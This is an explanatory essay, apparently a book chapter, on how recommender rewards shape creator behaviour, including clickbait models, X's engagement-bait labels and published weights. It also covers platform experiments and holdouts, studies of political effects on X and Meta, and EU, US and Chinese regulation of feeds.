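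Hron and colleagues suggest running such a model before launching a new ranker, because experiments on creators are difficult. Creators take time to adapt, and a platform can't put them in separate test groups without limiting who sees their work. With the film data, describing tastes with 50 numbers instead of three gave creators a stronger incentive to aim at men, who made up 71% of users.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) also lets creators choose the quality of their items, with higher quality costing more. Whether creators specialise depends on how much users' tastes differ and how expensive it is to do well on everything at once. Suppose an item that fully pleases one group costs 1, and an item that fully pleases two groups costs (√2)^β. With β = 1, the second item costs 1.41, which is less than the cost of two separate items, so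 creators aim at everyone. With β = 4, it costs 4, which is more than two separate items, so they specialise. Specialisation can also let creators profit at equilibrium, which suggests that they face less competition.

### Quality and bait

In both models, an item gets more exposure by matching users' tastes better. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) also lets creators use bait, which raises engagement with less effort than quality does but makes the item worse for the user. In its model, users accept a recommended item only if it leaves them at least as well off as doing something else.

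Here is a simplified version with one creator and one viewer. The creator chooses an amount of quality q and an amount of bait b. The viewer gains 1 + q − b from watching, and watches only if that isn't negative. The creator's payoff is

a·q + m·b − q²/2 − k·b

where a and m are the reach that the ranker gives for each unit of quality and bait, q²/2 is the cost of quality and k is the cost of a unit of bait.

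If m is greater than k, each unit of bait leaves the creator better off, so the creator adds bait until the viewer is about to leave, at b = 1 + q. Each extra unit of quality then also lets the creator add another unit of bait, so the creator's best choice is q = a + m − k. If m is less than k, the creator uses no bait and chooses q = a.

| | a | m | k | Quality | Bait | Viewer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
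| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| More reach for quality | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Less reach for bait | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Much less reach for bait | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Much less for bait, more for quality | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Costlier bait | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Random order | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As long as bait is worthwhile for creators, a proxy that rewards quality more leads them to produce more of both quality and bait, and viewers are no better off. Rewarding bait slightly less reduces both. Viewers benefit only once bait is no longer worthwhile, and from then on a higher reward for quality raises only quality.

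The row for costlier bait matches a surprising result that Immorlica and colleagues prove for the full model, in which several creators compete for users with the same tastes. As the cost of bait rises, the average quality of what users consume falls, because creators have to spend more on bait to reach a given score and have less left for quality. The proof covers only cases in which raising the score with bait still costs less than raising it with quality. In the small game, creators would stop using bait if its cost rose above 0.5.

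They also prove that if all users are identical, random recommendations leave them better off than engagement ranking, provided that an item made with no effort is still worth something to them. If users differ in how much bait they tolerate, either method can be better for them. With many groups of users who differ in this way, a platform can get more engagement by ranking on quality than by ranking on engagement, because under engagement ranking each creator targets a single group and invests little in quality.

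The weakest assumption is that viewers can tell how much bait an item contains before they choose it. Real clickbait works because they can't, so a creator can add bait without adding quality, at least until viewers learn to avoid that creator.

The model also predicts that better items contain more bait. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on Milli and colleagues' Twitter data, measuring a tweet's quality by its likes and its bait by its anger. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.131 in the algorithmic feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. But likes are an engagement signal, so the result may show only that angry tweets attract likes.

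### Making bait unprofitable

A platform can make bait unprofitable by punishing it or by reducing what it earns. X punishes it through its payments to creators. According to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026), X announced in July that creators who solicited engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, would lose their place in its revenue-sharing programme and could be suspended. X also said it would credit views of copied posts to the original uploader, even if the copier had added a watermark or an introduction. It had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in a single payment cycle.

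X's newest defence is meant to withhold credit for actions that a post asks for. On 19 November 2026, X added labels to its code for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off. A spam check that uses Grok, X's language model, applies the labels. X says the reply label removes predicted replies from the post's ranking. The other labels do the same for clicks and shares, including shares by copied link or direct message.

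X turned part of this on in early December. The public code shows that the system now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts whenever it builds a feed. The code doesn't contain the last switch, which makes the ranker act on the labels, so outsiders can't confirm that labelled posts are losing credit. They probably are, because the lookups would otherwise be wasted, though X could be measuring the likely effect first.

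In the earlier example, post A scored 0.064 under the December weights before its author added "agree or disagree?" and 0.164 afterwards. A reply label would leave only the credit for likes and lower the score to 0.014. The author gains 0.10 if X misses the bait and loses 0.05 if X catches it. If reach rises in proportion to the score, adding the question reduces average reach only when X catches more than two-thirds of such posts. The label also removes credit for sincere replies, so someone who asks for help with a visa form will lose reach if Grok mistakes the question for bait.

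Demoting the whole post would deter creators even at a lower detection rate, but each mistake would do more damage. X has built such a demotion but left it off. It would cut a post's score by 70% for people who don't follow its author if the post gets more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. A flood warning could easily meet that test and be demoted by mistake.

Withholding credit works best when the rule is simple. For example, X gives no credit for views of clips below a minimum length. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* interprets this as a defence against people who attach a two-second clip to a text post to raise its score.

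A platform can also reward creators for satisfaction measured after viewing, as YouTube does with valued watchtime. If the score in the small game equalled the viewer's gain, m would be −1 and the creator would use no bait. But a model trained on few survey answers misses some bait, and if it cut m only from 0.5 to 0.2, the viewer would gain nothing. Immorlica and colleagues still think ranking by noisy estimates of quality may be worthwhile, even for a platform that wants engagement.

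Randomised exposure weakens the incentives for both quality and bait. If half of the creator's exposure in the small game were random, a and m would fall by half, quality would drop from 1.4 to 0.65, and bait would drop from 2.4 to 1.65. Bait would disappear only if more than four-fifths of exposure were random, and quality would then be below 0.2. A little randomness helps a platform discover new items, but it is a poor way to reduce bait.

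Mechanism design looks for rules under which creators do best by behaving as the platform wants. Immorlica and colleagues mention a 2023 model by Buening and colleagues in which creators choose the click rates of their items while the platform learns about them over time. In such a setting, a platform could stop recommending any creator whose click rate is too high given how many of the people who click are satisfied. Suppose it allows a click rate of 10% for videos that satisfy half of the people who click. A creator who doubles that rate with a misleading thumbnail gets twice as many clicks until the platform has enough evidence to stop recommending them. That deters creators who want to stay on the platform, but someone with disposable accounts can take the extra clicks and start again with a new account.

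### Whether to publish the weights

People began turning X's weights into advice the day X published them in August 2026. Malk told creators in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that a shared link was worth 40 likes and that one report could destroy a post. In both claims, Malk overlooked that the weights multiply predicted probabilities. Four days later, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relayed a Business Insider report on how to work within the system. Later that month, Houghton (2026) advised musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* to end promotional posts with a question and get fans to comment within 15 minutes. Houghton also warned that posts with outside links lose reach, although the published weights include a small positive one for following such a link.

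Three months later, X's code included a check for posts that ask people to copy the post's link, one of the two actions with the highest weight, so publishing the weights may have changed what creators asked for. But X's July rule against soliciting replies came before the release, and the reply girls didn't need a published formula. Creators can learn what a ranker rewards by watching which posts do well, so secrecy mainly slows them down.

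Hron and colleagues warn that software like theirs could help people game a real recommender whose code is public. In a Knight First Amendment Institute article about Twitter's 2023 code release, Narayanan argued that the risk of gaming is not in principle a reason for secrecy, because platforms can detect gaming and make their rankers more resistant to it.

Immorlica and colleagues go further and argue that publishing the formula could raise quality, because creators would spend less effort working out how to game it. Users might not benefit, however. In the small game, when the effort needed for bait falls from 0.3 to 0.1, quality rises from 1.2 to 1.4, but bait rises by the same amount and the viewer's gain stays at zero.

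The better argument for publishing is that it lets outsiders check the platform's choices. Twitter had published the weight on replies, so Epstein and colleagues could suggest why X's feed didn't match its users' values. In August 2026, a blogger found exemptions in X's code that the company hadn't mentioned in its announcement. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* reports that the check for coordinated reply spam skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and never penalises replies from government accounts or accounts with a high internal reputation score. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, X can also demote replies without labelling them. X's new page for users lists only labels, so it wouldn't show those demotions.

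Publishing code allows only a limited audit. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code brings clarity, because Grok's role in choosing posts is unclear. X's Keith Coleman told TechCrunch, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that people can run the ranker themselves, but Onyx Digital Intelligence points out that X uses a larger model than the one it released. X also withheld the instructions for the language model that flags reply spam, to "reduce gameability". In 2023, Twitter withheld most of its classifiers for rule violations. Narayanan called that a significant omission, because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone.

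There is a better case for keeping detection rules secret than for keeping weights secret, because spammers could test their posts against a published rule until one passed. Independent auditors could inspect the secret rules. The weights show what a platform has chosen to reward, and creators can partly infer them anyway.

### When content costs almost nothing to make

A ranker that anyone can run is more useful to someone who can produce drafts cheaply. A creator could have a language model write 100 versions of a post, score them all and publish the winner. As with a search against a reward model, the winner may be the version the ranker overrates most. This would help less on X itself if X's full model makes different errors from the released one.

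Low costs also make it worthwhile to try tricks that earn little. Suppose a reply under a celebrity's post earns its author an average of two cents. Few people would spend a minute writing one, but if a chatbot can do it for a hundredth of a cent, posting thousands is profitable. Even if the platform removes 95% of them before anyone sees them, the average return per reply posted is a tenth of a cent, or ten times the cost. Penalizing accounts does little to deter this if new accounts are also cheap.

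The public evidence from 2026 shows that X takes the problem seriously, but not how much easier it has become to game the reward. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X posted live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam for 24 hours in July, showing how the spam changed as X tried to counter it. X's code also includes automatic 30-day labels for replies that look like "LLM slop", gibberish or spam posted within seconds. The 1.5 million stolen posts show that copying was already easy without a language model.

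X has had to loosen these labels to protect ordinary conversation. Since 24 November, it has not applied them to replies to posts that mention the replier by name, and in early December it extended the exemption to people answering a reply to their own post. The separate check for coordinated spam has similar safeguards. A language model flags suspect accounts, but fixed rules discard the result if, for instance, the thread's author has already replied to the account. Spammers can exploit such exemptions. If replies take almost no effort to produce, even the small threads that the coordinated-spam check ignores may be worth flooding.

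The same tools can make good work easier to produce, for example by helping with editing or subtitles. If they halved the effort needed for a given level of quality in the small game's starting position, quality would double to 2.8, but bait would rise to 3.8 and the viewer would still gain nothing. If bait were already unprofitable, quality would double from 1 to 2 and the viewer's gain would rise from 2 to 3.

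## Testing a reward and checking it for harm

Platforms test a new reward before relying on it because nobody can tell from the formula alone how people will respond. They replay old records, try the reward on a small share of users, survey some of those users, and keep another group on the old system for months. Each later test catches some problems that the earlier ones miss, but all four can miss harm caused by how creators respond to the reward.

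### Replaying old records

The easiest way to test a new ranker is on past requests, which doesn't change anyone's feed. Engineers work out which item the new ranker would have put first for each request, then look up how the user reacted to it. But the log contains a reaction only if the old ranker showed the same item. If the two rankers agree on 70% of requests, engineers have no reactions to the new ranker's choices for the other 30%, which are the only requests where the choice of ranker matters.

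Platforms can fill this gap by showing random picks on a few requests. If a platform shows a random pick from 50 candidates on 2% of a million requests, the pick will match the new ranker's choice in about 400 of those 20,000 cases. If 5% of these 400 users clicked, the new ranker's true click rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%, which is too wide to distinguish most rewards. Reweighting the records, as Jeunen and colleagues did with action weights, uses them more efficiently but becomes unreliable when the new policy differs greatly from the old one.

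Replay also holds the rest of the feed fixed. A user who enjoyed the one cake video in the log might tire of cake videos if the new ranker showed ten. If the log records only clicks, a reward that increases regretted clicks will look like an improvement. Netflix's engineers have often seen gains on past data disappear in live tests.

### A small live experiment

Next, the platform uses the new reward to choose recommendations for perhaps 1% of users, selected at random, and compares them with another 1% whose recommendations still use the old one. The team names a metric it hopes to improve and several guardrail metrics that must not get worse, such as reports, blocks or the number of people who open the app.

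A test can be too small for a guardrail to detect harm. Say each group has 500,000 people, of whom 2% report a post in a given week. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.055 percentage points between the groups, so even if the test shows no difference, the new reward could still have increased reports by 2.7%. Finding no significant harm therefore doesn't show that any harm is small. To show that, the team has to set a limit on harm in advance and release the change only if the worse end of the confidence interval stays within it. This takes more users, because halving the uncertainty requires four times as many.

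Adding guardrail metrics makes false alarms more likely. With 20 unrelated metrics and the usual 5% significance threshold, a harmless change has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Staff who see false alarms every week may start dismissing real ones. Repeating the test on new users is a better response, since a chance result is unlikely to recur on the same metric.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If a reward raises satisfaction by 1% for 95% of users and lowers it by 10% for the other 5%, average satisfaction still rises by 0.45%. Pinterest found such a problem because it already tracked core and non-core users separately. A platform can't do this when it doesn't know which users belong to the group. For example, few users tell a video app about a health condition.

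### Surveys during the test

Surveys can identify such groups, and they can detect regret that doesn't show up in behaviour. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes external surveys of regret to check whether a platform serves users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". If many people regret their time on a platform or report losing control over it, the institute treats that as evidence that the design is failing them.

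In a live experiment, the platform can put the same question to random members of both groups. The comparison is biased if the new feed drives unhappy people away before they can answer. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. On the old feed, 300 people regret their time there. On the new feed, 400 do, but 150 of them leave before the survey. If everyone who remains answers, regret appears to fall from 30% to 29% (250 of 850). Surveying the people who left as well would correct this, provided they reply.

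A survey that asks only whether recommendations are relevant can miss harm to a particular group. *Quantifying the Engagement Trap* (Lex, 2026) surveyed 302 people with and without ADHD about their experience of short-video recommendations, recruiting them through Prolific, an online service that finds research participants. Both groups found the recommendations relevant, but people with ADHD reported significantly more time blindness (losing track of time), regret afterwards and emotional distress.

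The study is correlational, so it can't show that rewarding engagement caused the difference. People with ADHD often lose track of time in other activities too, and might report the same problem with a video game. The headline of TU Graz's announcement, *Kurzvideo-Algorithmen als digitale Falle für Menschen mit ADHS*, calls the algorithms a "digital trap", which is a stronger claim than a correlational study can support. A stronger test would randomly assign people with and without ADHD to an engagement-ranked feed or an alternative, then check whether the alternative narrowed the gap between the two groups. Participants in Lex's study commented on several ideas for more suitable designs, but nobody used them in a real feed.

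### Long-run holdouts

A short test can't show whether people get bored, form habits or leave after several months. To find out, platforms keep a holdout group on the old system. Facebook's holdout for quality terms, for example, showed one result after a month and the opposite after two years.

Holdouts are much worse at detecting how creators respond, because creators make items for the ranker that serves most people and the holdout draws on the same supply. In this invented example, the new reward first improves the feed and then encourages creators to make more bait. The numbers are the average value of a session to the user.

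| | Before creators adapt | After creators adapt |
|---|---|---|
| New reward, 99% of users | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Old reward, holdout | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Difference | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The holdout shows a steady gain of 0.3, although everyone is now worse off than before the change. A platform could detect the decline by tracking the value of sessions over time, but it would have to rule out other causes, such as an election or a new competitor. It could also introduce the reward in one country where people mostly watch local creators and compare it with similar countries. This comparison would include the effects of creators' responses, but the platform would have only a handful of countries to compare instead of millions of users.

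A holdout also withholds improvements from some users, which matters most when the improvement is a safeguard. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal TikTok review, obtained by Bloomberg, described a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after the feed had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from the company.

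Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. But a group that size is hard to justify on statistical grounds. On a service with 500 million users, a 10% holdout contains 50 million people, but 2.5 million would be enough to measure a complaint rate of 1% to within about 0.012 percentage points. A platform could also exclude minors from holdouts that withhold safeguards, and end such tests as soon as the benefit is clear.

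### A one-week change that lasted for months

Engineers who test a change usually assume that its effects stop once they turn it off. The June 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues on the celebrity videos that told people to go to sleep shows that this assumption can be wrong.

The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. If they opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a bonus to the scores of reminder videos until one appeared in their feed. Each person therefore got at most one boosted video, while a typical user sees about 400 videos a day. 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

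Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 people from each group for eight more weeks. These are the differences between the groups, using weekly data.

| | Campaign week | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app | +2.1% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable difference |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +3.6% to +6.9% for all eight weeks |
| Time on live streams | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

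Their explanation is that the recommender learned from the campaign that some people wanted more celebrity videos. Live streams, which the short-video ranker doesn't choose, didn't gain. After the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, and books a 2.4% smaller share. Categories that had been popular with fans of celebrity videos before the campaign generally gained more.

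The lasting rise in use is well established, but this explanation is less certain. Games went from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommendations, and celebrity videos from 2.03% to about 2.04%. Such small shifts can hardly explain weeks of extra late-night viewing. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, since people became more likely to watch what it recommended in almost all of them. Alternatively, the reminders may have got some people into the habit of staying up late, and people may watch more games and fewer book videos at 3 a.m. The theory also predicts the biggest changes among people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences aren't statistically significant.

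Whatever the mechanism, platforms need to reshuffle users between tests. If engineers had reused the same two groups to test a new feature the following week, they would have credited the feature with a rise in late-night use that it didn't cause. Platforms also need to keep measuring after a test ends, because turning off a bonus doesn't erase what the model has learned from it.

Both groups share parts of one model, so reactions from the treatment group can also change the control group's recommendations. This makes the groups more alike and the measured effect too small. The error is probably modest with only 10% of users in the treatment group, but it would grow if that group included half of all users.

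The platform had planned the campaign as a public service. A team would call it a success if they judged it by engagement, but probably a failure if they judged it by sleep. The experiment measured neither sleep nor well-being.

### Experiments from outside the platforms

Academics usually can't change a platform's reward, but they can change which feed people use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. They recruited the users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately.

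| Change compared with people who didn't switch, in percentage points | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

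All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. When people switched the algorithm on, an index of all the political opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people supported or how warmly they felt about each party.

The feeds differed in ways that could explain this. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists wrote 21.5% and 27.3% respectively. The algorithm also promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds even if they switched back to chronological order. Gauthier and colleagues argue that switching the algorithm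 off had no effect because people who had used it before the experiment were already following the accounts it had shown them.

This is a plausible reason to expect lasting effects, but the experiment didn't observe them directly. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that the effects persist after people return to a chronological feed, but the researchers didn't follow anyone through switching to the algorithm and back. The two comparisons involve different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to the algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the contrast, but it can't rule out personality differences as the cause.

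The comparison in which the algorithm was switched on also included only 1,206 people, and the effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Most participants self-reported whether they had stuck to their assigned feed. Because the experiment compared X's whole algorithm with none, it can't show whether the weight on replies, or any other part of the reward, favoured conservative posts. X has since replaced that algorithm.

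### Why the 2020 election studies found nothing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Some replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Others removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, according to the summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

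These results agree with the experiment on X where the studies are most comparable. Switching off the algorithm had no political effect on X either. Switching it on did change some opinions there, but the Meta studies couldn't test that on people who had never used the algorithm. Party loyalty and feelings about the parties didn't change on X in either direction. The opinions that did change were about current events and policy priorities, and these are probably less fixed.

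Differences between the platforms may also explain some of the gap. X has a more political audience, and its 2023 algorithm favoured one side. A ranker that promotes both sides equally could strengthen each person's existing views without changing the average. Gauthier and colleagues also point to an experiment in which people gave up Facebook in 2018 and became less polarised. Leaving the platform removes the accounts people follow as well as the ranking, so the result fits their explanation.

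The null results are therefore good evidence that turning off a ranked feed for a few months won't undo polarisation, but much weaker evidence that the ranking had no influence in earlier years, when people were deciding whom to follow.

### Trials of alternative rankings

Researchers have also tested feeds that rank by something other than engagement. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension on X to move down posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. After ten days, people's feelings about the two parties were 2.1 points closer together on a 100-point scale.

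Stray and colleagues tried a similar approach for longer and on three platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed the feeds that 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It randomly gave each person the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives:

- One moved up constructive posts, such as those showing compassion or curiosity.
- Another also moved down insults and moral outrage.
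- A third added posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings.

Across all five rankings, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth towards the parties shrank by 1.5 points. In the United States that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. Only the ranking that also moved down outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044) had significant effects by themselves. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

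These effects are small, and the rankings also made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. A platform that used a satisfaction survey as its only guardrail would have rejected the ranking with the largest effect on polarisation. The news ranking also inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, which may explain some of the complaints.

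The effect on time differed by platform. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform can be at the point where any social benefit would reduce engagement. The result for X supports this, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people may have spent some of the extra time on their phones otherwise. X's formula also puts large weights on replies and shares, so X may never have been maximising time.

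Several features of the trial limit what it can show about a full launch. All participants had agreed to install an extension, and 62% leaned Democratic. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though dropouts didn't differ significantly from those who stayed. (Google's Jigsaw unit, which built the classifiers behind the first two rankings, partly funded those tests.) The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because creators would have a reason to write more constructively. That may be right, but creators could also learn to game the classifier, for example by inventing touching stories if the ranking promoted compassionate posts.

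### What the law reaches

Regulators and courts have begun to examine recommenders, but only some of their measures reach the reward itself.

The European Union has gone furthest. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission announced a case against TikTok over "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The case was brought under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 34 of the Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did neither adequately.

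This case concerns the reward because it challenges what TikTok counts as interest. The Commission objects that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as a positive sign and recommends more. Martin reports that officials want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. The officials also found that TikTok's methods for varying the feed don't work and that "not interested" stops working after a while, which resembles the relapses in Kaplan and colleagues' tests.

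Investigators used internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. This approach is reasonable for showing that a feed becomes repetitive, but it doesn't establish how much each part of the reward contributes or how much harm the repetition causes. TikTok had not commented when Martin's article appeared, but three days later Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reported that the company disputes the findings. TikTok can still challenge the evidence. If the Commission confirms the findings, it could fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

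In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health by designing addictive services, a finding that bears only indirectly on the recommender's reward. The damages were $6 million. *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that the companies asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favour. Meta argued that she was addicted to content other people had posted, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Section 230 is the US law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

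The judge refused both requests in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube was also contesting the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Even if the verdict stands, an award of damages gives a company a financial reason to avoid addictive design but leaves its engineers to decide which signal or weight to change.

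Meta's argument is difficult to apply to a recommender. Other people did make the videos, but the company chose the reward that selected and ordered them. However, if a court held a platform liable whenever its ranking showed someone harmful but legal posts, the platform might remove much useful material about topics such as eating disorders.

China already requires platforms to register their algorithms with regulators, avoid addictive models and let people turn off personalised recommendations. Peng (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?*, presents two newspaper columns on ByteDance's Hongguo app, whose users watch short dramas for an average of 150 minutes a day. One columnist, Pan Gaofeng, argues that there is a gap between China's rules and actual products, and wants regulators to examine whether algorithms reward completion and time spent. Hongguo has stopped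 giving viewers credits for watching and added reminders to rest. Those changes affect the incentives and interface around the recommender, but may not change its reward.

US states have mostly regulated other features. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, restrict feeds that use a minor's personal data unless a parent agrees. These laws limit personalisation, so a feed that showed every teenager the posts with the most engagement could still comply. The technology trade group NetChoice has challenged California's law in court. TikTok has reached a settlement with Alabama, but Commission officials say it addresses the recommender in less depth than their own case does.

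| Measure | Does it reach the reward? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EU case on TikTok's rabbit holes | Yes, it challenges the use of engagement as a sign of interest | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| EU case on TikTok's addictive design | Partly, along with autoplay and infinite scroll | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| EU's proposed KIDS Act | Yes, for children's feeds | Proposed in September 2026 |
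| Los Angeles verdict | Indirectly, through damages | Judge upheld it in June 2026; both companies contested it in July |
| Chinese rules | Yes, in banning addictive models | In force, with doubts about enforcement |
| California and New York laws | No, they restrict personalised feeds for minors | Passed in 2024 |

The KIDS Act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform could give survey predictions 1% of the total weight, leave the other 99% on viewing time and replies, and claim to comply. To prevent this, a regulator would have to know the weights and how much each signal changes the order of the feed.

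It would also have to decide what counts as a better signal. The Knight-Georgetown Institute ranks users' own settings first, because people use them to say directly what they want. Where few people use them, it suggests using the accounts people follow, representative surveys, or predictions based on survey answers. The institute would accept predicted engagement only with evidence that users want the results. But the experiment on X weakens the case for using followed accounts, because the algorithm changed whom people followed. A platform that replaced viewing time with followed accounts could still reward choices that its earlier reward helped produce.
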